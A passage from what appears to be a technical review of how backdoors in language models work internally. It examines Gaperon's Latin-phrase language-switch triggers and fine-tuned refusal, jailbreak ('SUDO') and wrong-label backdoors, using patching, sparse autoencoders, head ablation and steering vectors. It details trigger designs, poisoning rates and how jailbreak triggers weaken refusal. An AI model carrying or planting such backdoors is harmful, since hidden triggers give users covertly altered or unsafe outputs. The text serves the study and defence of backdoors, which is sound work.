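| Components | single heads in every layer, no MLPs | MLPs and whole attention layers, and single heads only in layers 3 to 6 |

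A difference in scale may explain much of the conflict. Suppose the strongest head in the Lasnier study raises the log probability of the French token by 0.3. If the token starts out unlikely, this is about the same as raising its logit by 0.3 relative to the others. The whole switch accounts for about 6.4 points of D in the Kulumba study, so such a head would contribute roughly 5% of it, though this conversion is approximate because the studies use different scores. A head can rank first among 1,024 and still contribute only a small part of the total, and a 5% effect would be hard to see in measurements that vary as much between prompts as those for layer 17.

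Testing whole layers could also hide such heads, because each attention layer has 32 heads, and if some push towards French and others away from it, their effects partly cancel. The Kulumba team did not individually patch the heads in layers 27 and 30 that stood out in the other study.

The damaged inputs probably widened the gap between the results. With a fake Latin trigger, the model still processes text normally, so a restored late head has normal activations around it. Noise often made the model produce nonsense, and a patched component may then have less effect than it would in a working model. Kulumba's team repeated the last MLP measurement with common words, but did not repeat the attention layer measurements.

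The scores also measure different effects. After a Latin phrase, more Latin may well be among the model's likely continuations. A head that made further Latin less likely would raise the probability of the French token and so count as important in the Lasnier study, but it would leave D unchanged unless it also affected the listed French or English tokens.

Lasnier and colleagues patched in average activations. Using activations from the same prompt instead makes results less stable, because those activations also carry whatever a head writes about that prompt's content.

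Layer 17's attention has the second-largest effect in the Kulumba study, and head 26 in that layer is among the top ten for both the French and the German trigger in the Lasnier study. Nobody has checked whether this head produces most of the 22%. Kulumba and colleagues found that switching off the layer's attention, or its heads one by one, did not reduce the trigger's effect much. Layer 17 may therefore help without being necessary, or matter only for some prompts, as they suspect.

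The two studies fit a split mechanism, although the trigger's path may join the ordinary machinery somewhat before the last MLP. Lasnier's team identifies three heads that matter strongly to both the French trigger and ordinary French text. One is in layer 27 and two are in layer 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly classify triggered text as English. Heads this late could supply part of the 38% that reaches the output without the last MLP.

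The sharing is only partial even there. The average outputs of the head in layer 27 after the French trigger and after French text have a cosine similarity of 0.37. That is well above chance, but only about 14% of the squared length of one output lies along the other's direction.

Head 26 in layer 17 is not one of the three, but five heads are on both lists for French in this model, so it could be one of the other two. If it isn't, it would be a good candidate for a private component, because it would respond to two triggers made of different words and matter little to ordinary French. Ablating it on French text, German text and text with each trigger would test this with little compute.

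## Whether the features that detect a trigger are the ones that control the output

Attention heads and MLP layers are fairly large units. Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French trigger from working by corrupting the whole residual stream at the last position, but this also harmed the model's ordinary abilities. Antoun and colleagues therefore looked for smaller units by training sparse autoencoders on activations from Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B. They then tested which features respond to the triggers and which change the output.

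### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes a number h for each feature. Its decoder has a fixed direction d for each feature and computes

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a constant vector. A feature is active when its h is above zero, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the training loss as

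‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. Most of Antoun's autoencoders are JumpReLU autoencoders, which set h to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

Suppose the stream is x = (5.1, 2.9), with b = (1, 1) and d₁ = (2, 1). If the encoder gives h₁ = 2 and zero for every other feature, the reconstruction is (1, 1) + 2 × (2, 1) = (5, 3), which is close to x. To ablate feature 1, a researcher sets h₁ to zero and passes on the remaining (1, 1). To steer with it, the researcher adds a multiple of d₁ to the stream on a prompt where the feature was not active.

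Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. The two are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately, so a feature can be active on exactly the right inputs while its direction has little effect on later layers.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed and size, so they are not a fixed list of the model's parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

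### Separating the trigger from a request for French

A feature that is active after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" could be responding to the trigger, or it could be active whenever the model is about to write French. Antoun and colleagues compared three kinds of text to tell these apart:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end;
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language;
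- 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture, with any that contained a trigger removed.

The translation requests matter most for deciding whether a backdoor reuses existing components. If a feature is active on both these requests and triggered prompts, the model may use it for French, for translation or for following instructions, in which case a backdoor that needs the feature is reusing an existing component. Features that are active only on triggered prompts belong to the trigger.

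The team scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature was called a detector if it had a high F1, and a causal handle if either ablating it stopped the triggered switch or steering with it made the model switch without a trigger. Ablation results counted only if the model still switched at least half the time when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activation.

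This design has two weaknesses. The comparison texts contain no fake Latin phrases similar to the triggers Lasnier and colleagues used, so a feature that detects the trigger perfectly in this test might respond to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English text. The ranking also favours features that are active only when the trigger is present. If the trigger worked by activating an ordinary "write French" feature, that feature would also be active on translation requests and get a low F1. The team tested only the ten highest-ranked features with an F1 above 0.05, so it could easily have missed features that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks.

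### Detectors at every site, control at one

The main comparison is at layer 15 of the 8B model. Antoun and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. These are the best results for each:

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Switching after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
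| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

In the best run for each language, ablation cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3% and the rate of German from 92% to 0%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and the 95% intervals for the drops are 70 to 87 percentage points for French and 86 to 97 for German. Those intervals don't account for the team picking the best of several runs. Entries in the same row of the table can also come from different runs.

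The difference between sites is less surprising given that the residual stream at the last position already carries the trigger's signal by layer 15. The attention and MLP outputs are only what that layer adds to the stream, so removing a feature from them would leave the existing signal in place, however well the feature detects the trigger.

The high F1 scores are consistent with a first stage that only the backdoor uses, but they depend heavily on how the team trained the autoencoders. For the table above, triggered examples made up about 1% of the training data. An autoencoder trained on data where a phrase is that common will probably learn a feature for it, whether or not the phrase is a backdoor trigger. With triggered examples at about 0.02%, the best F1 at this layer was still 0.95 for both triggers, but the median across runs fell from 1.00 to 0.32 for French and to 0.70 for German.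 Training another autoencoder with a harmless Latin phrase in 1% of examples would show how strongly a perfect F1 score indicates a feature specific to the backdoor.

### What ablation does to ordinary French

Antoun and colleagues did not measure whether ablating these features also damages ordinary French. Their closest measurement is how often the model returned to English on triggered prompts, which was 89% after the French ablation and 97% after the German one.

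In the autoencoder used for both of the best results, feature 11807 detects the trigger with a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 1.0. With 5,000 triggered prompts, that means about ten false positives in all of the comparison text. Zeroing a feature has no effect where it is inactive, so removing this one could hardly affect ordinary French.

A single feature also accounts for most of the effect. The best single ablation in each run lowered French by 67 points and German by 90. The team does not say which feature was ablated, but 11807 is the only one in the German analysis with an F1 above 0.5. If 11807 is that feature, the German trigger depends at layer 15 on a feature that ordinary text almost never activates. This is probably the strongest feature-level evidence for a private signal path.

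The ablation may remove more than the trigger signal. The residual autoencoders that gave valid results at this layer all aimed for an average of one active feature per token. If the trigger feature is nearly the only active one at the last trigger token, zeroing it leaves little except the constant b, as in the invented example. That would erase almost all the information at that position, which is enough by itself to stop the trigger. In a run with a larger dictionary, ablation left 28% of continuations in French and only 47% in English. The remaining quarter were in neither language, so the ablation had disrupted more than the trigger.

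The team could not use autoencoders with a target of five active features for a finer test, because their reconstructions alone reduced the rate of triggered switching to 0% for French and to 11% and 33% for German.

### Why steering into German failed

Removing a feature (ablation) stopped the German trigger from working, but adding one (steering) almost never produced German. In a sweep over nearly all layers of the 8B model, steering into German worked at most 1% of the time, while steering into French worked up to 54% of the time, at layer 22. In the 1B model, the two interventions were effective at different layers. At layer 8, steering into French worked 98% of the time, but ablation did almost nothing. At layer 12, ablation lowered German by 86 points, but steering into German worked 4% of the time.

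Antoun and colleagues attribute the German failure to how little German was in the models' training data. But the one feature that worked well, with a 93% success rate, came from an autoencoder they trained without triggered text. The model's German is evidently good enough for steering, so the problem must be the features or how strongly the team added them.

The strength is a likely culprit. The team added

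α × m × d

to the activation, where α ranged from 0.5 to 4 and m was an estimate of the feature's largest activation on prompts without a trigger. For a feature that is active only on the trigger, m should be close to zero, and the intervention then adds almost nothing. If the team applied the formula as written, the best detectors were bound to fail, and their failure says little about whether they could control the output.

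The successful steering results fit this explanation. The autoencoder that steered into French 89% of the time has a second French feature, number 16568, which is active on every triggered prompt. Its precision is only 0.49, so it is active about as often on other text. The autoencoders trained without triggers, whose features must be active on ordinary text, steered well into both languages. Repeating the test with m measured on triggered prompts would be an easy way to settle this.

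Another possible reason is that a feature's effect can depend on context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. The direction varied most for features linked to operations such as copying a word from the prompt. A German trigger feature might be of this kind, necessary for the switch but dependent on the rest of the residual stream for its effect.

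In ordinary models, too, the features that detect an input are often not the ones that control the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in Gemma 2 models an input score for matching the tokens that activate them and an output score for promoting the tokens associated with them. Few features scored high on both. High input scores appeared mostly in early layers, and high output scores mostly in the last third. Some features can still do both. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by how well they detected the topics of forum posts, filtered them with Arad's output score, and found that they steered Gemma 2 nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method.

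*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a version of Qwen3-8B that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 81%, but amplifying it on clean prompts never produced the behaviour. Amplifying another feature produced the behaviour on 78% of clean prompts, but suppressing it cut the attack success rate by only 14%. A backdoor may therefore involve several features, and an experiment that only suppresses features or only amplifies them will find only some of them.

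### Features that both triggers activate

Antoun and colleagues also checked whether the French and German triggers activate the same features. For each layer, they listed the residual-stream features that detected each trigger with an F1 of at least 0.8. In the 1B model, 10 layers had enough detectors to compare, and none had a feature on both lists. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 layers did, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.370. They conclude that the larger model has a partly reusable component for detecting triggers.

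These lists can be very short, which makes the index jumpy. Two of the layer 15 autoencoders show how much depends on the dictionary:

| Features in dictionary | French detectors | German detectors | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 11807 | 11807 | 1 |
| 131,072 | 110799 | 110799, 21403 | 0.5 |

Both rows use the same model, layer and triggers. The smaller dictionary has one feature for "a trigger is present", and the larger one adds a feature for the German trigger alone. In comparing the 1B and 8B models, the team used smaller dictionaries for the 1B model, so the figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable. But if larger dictionaries tend to split features, as in this example, that would reduce sharing in the 8B model. Dictionary size alone therefore doesn't easily explain why the 8B model showed more sharing.

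The random seed could also matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features least likely to reappear in a second training run mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text, and that each has little effect on the model's output. Three Latin words are a rare surface pattern, and the attention and MLP features that detect them fit this description quite well. The residual detectors fit it only in part, because ablating them has a large effect. Nobody has yet repeated the Gaperon count with several seeds.

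If both triggers activate a feature that ordinary text hardly ever activates, this would support the common trigger mechanism that Lasnier and colleagues suggested, unless the feature turns out to respond to strange Latin in general. It would not be evidence that the backdoors reuse existing components.

The shared feature also can't be the whole signal, because with the smaller dictionary in place, the model still wrote French after one trigger and German after the other. The difference could come from a weaker feature such as 16568, from how strongly 11807 is active, or from the earlier trigger tokens, which attention heads after layer 15 can still read.

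### Where the signal meets ordinary French

Models without backdoors have features for particular languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed the top two French features at each layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and the models became much worse at predicting French text but not most other text. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) typically found fewer than five such features per language in Llama 3.1 8B, with the strongest effects in the later layers.

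Nobody has tested whether removing Gaperon's ordinary French features at some layer also stops the French trigger from working. If it did, the backdoor would be using those features from that layer on.

The autoencoders trained without triggers come closest to such a test. At layer 15 they contained the feature that worked for German and another that steered the 8B model into French 91% of the time, so by the middle of the network the model has general features that can switch its output to either language. But when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the real stream, triggered prompts switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. If the trigger's signal at layer 15 were the same as these features, the reconstructions should have preserved it. This favours a separate signal path, but the evidence is weak because the reconstructions with five active features also lost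 the switch, despite having perfect trigger detectors.

The result is different at layer 26, where ablating features from the trigger-free autoencoders cut triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. None of the French features was a good detector (the best F1 was 0.17), yet the backdoor partly depended on them. The German result is more reliable, because the other JumpReLU autoencoders at this layer gave falls of 62 and 73 points for German but only 6 points for French. Layer 26 is also at the end of the range of layers where the probes of Kulumba and colleagues classified text with the French trigger as English. Some ordinary features that those probes don't detect may already carry the signal at this layer.

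After the last layer, the signal specific to the trigger has largely disappeared. The best French feature in the residual stream has a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, which means about 20,000 activations on the comparison text. If Antoun and colleagues counted one position per document, that is roughly what a feature for ordinary French output would give, since French makes up a quarter or more of the pretraining data. If they counted every token, 20,000 out of some 100 million is far too few for such a feature. Ablating this feature and the next two best did not reduce triggered French (the rate went from 71% to 77%), and steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret the three features as traces of a switch to French that has already been determined.

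In the 8B model, these results best fit a split mechanism, in which the trigger's path joins the components that process ordinary text somewhere between layers 15 and 26, rather than only at the last MLP. Early reuse fits poorly because at layer 15 both triggers activate a feature that barely activates on ordinary French. A fully isolated mechanism also fits poorly, since by layer 26 the German backdoor depends on features that an autoencoder can learn without seeing a trigger. The team also tried Gaperon-24B, but the autoencoders did not reliably converge.

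## Whether backdoors added by fine-tuning are built the same way

The Gaperon team planted its triggers during pretraining, but most researchers who study backdoors plant them by fine-tuning. Poisoned samples were extremely rare in Gaperon's training text, and the models trained on each one once. In a typical fine-tuning experiment, poisoned samples make up 3% to 10% of a small dataset that the model trains on many times.

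These conditions could favour either reuse or isolation. A backdoor can easily reuse the abilities a finished model already has. But the image backdoors that Li and colleagues studied were easiest to prune cleanly when there was a lot of poisoned data, which suggests that heavy poisoning might also produce a more separate mechanism in language models.

### Three backdoors in two chat models

The most detailed study of fine-tuned backdoors is by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They planted three backdoors, one at a time, in the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

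| Payload | Trigger | The attack succeeds if the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label | lines of Shakespeare around a news article | gives the attacker's topic for the article |
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" at the start | contains one exact refusal sentence |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request | contains none of a list of refusal phrases |

Each model trained for 16 passes over 1,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. Yu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves every original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

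new matrix = W + BA

Here B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training learns roughly 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA adds no heads or neurons, so the backdoor has to work through existing ones. But its weight changes are separate from the original weights by construction, since deleting BA everywhere would remove the backdoor along with the rest of the fine-tuning.

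Yu and colleagues first trained probes on the activation at the last input token. From layer 1 onwards, the probes distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy. This is limited evidence about the backdoor, because a probe at layer 1 may only be detecting that the text contains "SUDO" or some Shakespeare, which a model without a backdoor would probably represent too. Running the same probes on the original chat models would show how much of the accuracy is due to the backdoor.

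They also tested each probe on other layers. In the example they show, probes from layers after 17 work well on one another's layers, so the signal seems to keep roughly the same form across those layers. The signal might be specific to the trigger, or it might be the model's ordinary state when it is about to refuse.

### How they scored the heads

To rank attention heads, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered inputs and patched that average into runs on clean inputs, one head at a time. They then measured how much more likely the payload became:

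effect = P(payload | clean input, head patched)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean input)^(1/n)

P is the probability of the whole payload and n is its length in tokens, so each term is a typical probability per token. Without the exponent, long payloads would have tiny scores.

A head can score highly without changing what the model writes. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens and patching one head raises the typical probability of each token from 0.3 to 0.5. The effect is 0.2, about what the researchers found for head 31 in layer 30 of Llama-2 with the refusal backdoor. But the chance of producing the whole refusal only rises from about 1 in 170,000 (0.3¹⁰) to about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

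They therefore also removed the highest-scoring heads and measured the attack success rate on 256 triggered inputs:

| Model | Payload | No heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 95% |
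| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% | 31% |

The abstract states that removing about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats this claim. The claim holds for two of the six cases. The average fall is about 54%, and attack success for Qwen's refusal backdoor barely fell when its top 32 heads were removed.

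The refusal backdoor in Llama-2 still worked every time after the top-scoring head was removed, so a head can promote the payload strongly without being necessary. Antoun and colleagues similarly warn that Gaperon's late sparse features can rank highly because they take part in the final French output, even when changing them does not control the backdoor.

### One vector that switches the backdoor on and off

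Yu and colleagues then added up the average outputs of the 32 top heads to make a single "backdoor vector". They added it to the activation at the last token of clean inputs, or subtracted it on triggered ones, in one layer at a time. These are the attack success rates in the best layer for each case:

| Model | Payload | No trigger, vector added | Trigger, no vector | Trigger, vector subtracted |
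|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 48% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 66% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 85% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 48% | 100% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 27% | 79% | 56% |

Without the trigger or the vector, the rate was 0% in all six cases. Vectors made from random heads changed the rates by at most about 10 points, so adding just any vector of this kind doesn't produce the effect, although a fairer control would use random vectors of the same length as the real one. The real vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27.

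In five of the six cases, subtracting the vector lowered the rate more than removing the heads it came from. For Llama-2's refusal backdoor, subtracting the vector cut the rate to 5%, while removing the heads cut it only to 70%. Perhaps other heads write along the same direction and compensate when the top 32 are removed. The same kind of redundancy makes the Gaperon ablations hard to interpret.

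The vector is an average over triggered inputs, not a difference between triggered and clean ones, so it also includes whatever the 32 heads output on every input. Some of its effect may therefore be unrelated to the trigger.

### Why a small set of heads is not yet an isolated one

A backdoor's dependence on 3% of the heads doesn't show that it is an isolated mechanism, because ordinary behaviours also depend on small sets of heads. Elhelo and Geva, for example, could destroy Pythia's knowledge of capitals by removing a few heads. To show isolation, researchers need to show that the backdoor's heads contribute little to ordinary behaviours.

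Yu and colleagues did not test this for their 32 heads. The right test depends on the payload:

| Payload | Ordinary behaviour to test without the heads |
|---|---|
| Changed label | labelling articles that have no trigger |
| Fixed refusal | refusing harmful requests |
| Jailbreak | answering harmless requests |

For example, if removing the heads stopped the label backdoor but also halved accuracy on clean articles, the backdoor relied on heads that the model also uses to sort news.

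The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's label or the exact refusal sentence. A damaged model that produces nonsense gives neither, so it would look as if its backdoor had been removed. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a low attack success rate does not show that the model has started to give useful answers.

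The jailbreak results don't have this problem, because nonsense contains no refusal phrases and would count as a successful attack. When Llama-2's attack success rate fell to 4%, the model must have been refusing again. Its ordinary refusals therefore did not depend on the 32 heads, which is some evidence that those heads are specific to the backdoor. The model may instead have begun to refuse everything, which could be checked by giving it a few harmless requests.

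### Removing neurons instead of heads

A later study with the same first author comes closer to testing isolation. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, planted refusal, jailbreak and wrong-label backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again using LoRA with 10% poison. They gave every neuron a switch and used gradient descent to find which neurons to turn off. (They count each output of an attention or MLP weight matrix as a neuron.) The search looked for two subnetworks at once:

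- a large one that answers normally with or without the trigger;
- a small one that produces the payload when the trigger is present and doesn't answer normally when it is absent.

A penalty discouraged overlap between them. The table gives attack success on datasets that the researchers had not used for planting the backdoor, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model | Payload | Neurons removed | Attack success before, after | MMLU before, after |
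|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Refusal | 0.42% | 100%, 0.4% | 68.8%, 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 96.1%, 5.5% | 69.4%, 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | Wrong label | 0.14% | 100%, 30.1% | 69.7%, 66.4% |
| Qwen3 | Refusal | 0.18% | 99.6%, 5.5% | 75.5%, 75.7% |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 89.5%, 6.3% | 76.1%, 74.6% |
| Qwen3 | Wrong label | 0.08% | 100%, 6.6% | 77.2%, 76.3% |

MMLU is a weak check, because a model can retain many facts and still have lost the behaviour that the backdoor reused. Performance on the ordinary task for each payload is better evidence. On the original news dataset, the models without the wrong-label neurons still matched the expected labels on 100% of clean articles. For the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1, answers to harmful requests without the trigger kept 95% of their word overlap with the expected answers. These results are probably the strongest evidence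 that a backdoor can be separate from ordinary behaviour in a fine-tuned language model.

However, these results fit equally well with a split mechanism, in which a path used only by the backdoor connects the trigger to shared output components. Cutting that path would stop the backdoor and leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Removal can therefore show that some part of the backdoor is separate, but not that all of it is.

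Showing that would require the backdoor to run without the network's ordinary components. The small subnetwork for the refusal backdoor does something like this, since on its own it refused every triggered input and almost no clean ones. But it contains 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's, about 4 and 38 times as many as the researchers needed to remove. The extra neurons may well be ordinary ones that help produce the refusal. A fixed sentence is also about the easiest payload for such a small part of a network to produce.

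Yu and Fu's team reports that the small subnetwork's overlap with the large one is only 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen, and concludes that the backdoor is orthogonal to normal abilities. These figures cannot support that. The large subnetwork contains over 99.5% of all neurons, so a random set of 1.7% would overlap with it by

1.7% × 99.58% ≈ 1.69%

and a random 6.8% in Qwen by about 6.79%. Nearly the whole backdoor subnetwork lies inside the clean one, as almost any set of neurons would.

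*SafeSeek* also suggests that sparseness is not in itself a sign of a backdoor, because Llama's ordinary refusals depend on about as small a share of its components as the backdoors do. Removing the components it identified for refusal, 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Comparing the refusal neurons with those of the jailbreak backdoor would test quite directly whether the backdoor reuses them.

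A backdoor may share more with other learned behavior when fine-tuning changes only one layer than when it changes several. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) used adapters, the corrections that LoRA learns, in which only a few directions are active at a time. Removing the backdoor's circuit from an adapter stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts. With all 30 adapters that covered several layers, the model still followed instructions as well as before the removal. In two of the three base models, though, removing the circuit from a single-layer adapter usually also removed most of what the adapter had taught the model about following instructions. These results concern sharing inside the adapter, and a circuit that is separate there can still feed into the base model's ordinary output components.

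### Earlier evidence for the first MLP layers

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, located a fine-tuned backdoor somewhere else again. They trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to write toxic text after the phrase "albert and james". Poisoned samples made up 3% of the data. They then replaced one module at a time with its average output:

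| Layer | Attack success without its attention | Attack success without its MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% |
| 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 5 | 29% | 30% |
| 6 | 25% | 13% |
| 7 | 23% | 25% |
| 8 | 26% | 25% |

The starting rate was 29%. Removing either module in layer 1 broke the model's language, while removing modules after layer 8 made little difference. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early MLPs matter most to the backdoor, together with changes to the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens.

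In Gaperon, the last MLP stood out instead. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different kinds of experiment. Removing an early MLP disturbs everything after it, so an early component that helps recognise the trigger should look important in removal experiments. Patching a late MLP restores the effects of everything before it, so patching experiments should make a late component that writes the output look important.

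The GPT-2 backdoor was also weak, and another of their experiments makes its location less certain. Freezing the layer 2 MLP during fine-tuning limited the attack success rate to 14%, and freezing the layer 22 MLP limited it to 12%, even though removing late layers from the finished model had little effect. Training can evidently build this backdoor in more than one way.

Their toy models are more informative about sharing. These had three layers and learned strings of positive, negative and neutral words, with one positive word as a trigger for negative ones. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP with a simple matrix that acts along two directions, each with an adjustable strength. Changing the two strengths had these effects on the share of negative words among the model's ten likeliest next words:

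| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two negative words | 98% | 8% |
| Positive word, then trigger | 23% | 41% |

The same component served both ordinary negativity and the backdoor, yet the researchers could turn one down and the other up. This trained model therefore resembles the invented attention head, in which two behaviors share a component but use separate directions. Because the model was very small and the replacement was engineered, the result shows that this arrangement is possible but not that it is common.

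### Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one

Another way to find a backdoor is to compare the poisoned model with a clean version. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and found that the poisoned model's attention differed from the clean model's mainly in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this comparison does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that poisoning changed.

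An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose these are the average outputs of one head:

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Poisoned | 2.0 | 3.5 |

On triggered inputs, the models differ by 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. But they already differ by 1.0 without the trigger, because fine-tuning changed the head in general. The part that depends on both the poisoning and the trigger is

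(3.5 − 2.0) − (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.3

so more than 40% of the apparent backdoor effect has another cause. Comparing inputs within one poisoned model, as the Gaperon studies do, avoids most of this. The subtraction above would avoid it as well, as long as the clean model has had the same fine-tuning without the poison.

### Attention that moves to the trigger

Several studies find that attention heads in backdoored models attend strongly to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) examined text classifiers based on BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once. In a film review, one head attended mainly to the word "brilliant", but it switched to the trigger word "entirely" when that was present. Other heads shifted to the trigger from punctuation or words with little meaning. Removing the heads that shifted made the classifiers more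 accurate on triggered text, so the shift had some causal role.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) also reports that the trigger dominates attention in models of this type. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports distinctive attention patterns in poisoned models that generate text.

The head that attends to "brilliant" on clean text and to "entirely" on triggered text is evidence of reuse, because the trigger disrupts what the head normally does. But attention weights only show where a head reads from. The head could still write a different signal when it reads the trigger, and later layers could process that signal separately.

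A drift towards one word also requires such a word to exist, and the wrong-label backdoor in *SafeSeek* has no trigger phrase. Its trigger is a poetic style, which the researchers produced by having a language model rewrite the input as poetry. A model might learn to detect a fixed phrase precisely but a style only as text that is somehow unusual, and the two could involve different components. When the researchers removed neurons and tested on new datasets, this backdoor still succeeded far more often than the other two in Llama-3.1 but barely more often in Qwen3, so the evidence is mixed.

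Neither of the studies led by Miao Yu can separate the effect of the trigger from that of the payload, because each payload had its own trigger and dataset. Llama-2's refusal backdoor may have kept working after the loss of 32 heads because refusals are robust or because "Current year: 2024" is easy to detect. Pairing each of three triggers with each of three payloads would help separate the two effects. This would take nine fine-tuned models for each base model, which is feasible with LoRA.

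### Features that several payloads share

Mahmoud and colleagues compared backdoors with different triggers and payloads in Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten sparse features whose activity differed most between the clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two lists. They also tested a refusal backdoor that they had not used in the search. Suppressing one of the five features cut its success by 100%.

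The autoencoders were public ones made for the ordinary models, so the features probably existed before the backdoors did. This is evidence for reuse in the middle of the network, where Gaperon's trigger seemed most separate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but say their exact role is unclear. Their search also compares clean and poisoned models, so some of the shared features could reflect fine-tuning in general, though the interventions make it less likely that this fully explains them. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *Backdoor Collapse*. When they planted a new backdoor in a model that already had one, the two clustered together in the model's activations.

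In the same experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared two ways of planting a backdoor, which few studies do. They made a model misjudge sentiment, once with LoRA and once by editing weights with BadEdit. Intervening on the most effective of the five features cut attack success by 96% for the LoRA backdoor and 42% for the BadEdit one. Backdoors with the same kind of payload can therefore depend on different features if the attacker plants them differently.

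### Whether jailbreak triggers act on ordinary refusal

For a harmful backdoor, the closest question to the one about French is whether a jailbreak trigger works through the model's ordinary refusal mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in activation space largely controls refusal in many open chat models. Removing that direction from the weights disables refusal but leaves the model's text coherent.

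*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports that a jailbreak trigger consistently lowers a backdoored model's activation along the ordinary refusal direction, even when the user's request is the same. This is consistent with reuse, but a model that is about to comply will probably have low activation along that direction whatever the reason. A stronger test would hold the activation at its normal level while the trigger is present. If the model then refused, the trigger would have to be working through the refusal direction.

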